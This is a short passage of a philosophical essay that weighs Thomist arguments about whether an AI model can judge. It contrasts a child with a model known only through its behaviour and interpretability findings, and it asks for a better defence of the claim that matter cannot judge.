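With a child, Thomists can also rely on her being the same kind of being as they are. With a model, they have only its behaviour and whatever researchers can find inside it. People who count such findings as evidence can say in advance which results would persuade them. The experiments are unnecessary for anyone who holds that matter cannot judge, but that position requires a better defence of the claim about organs than article 9 gives.
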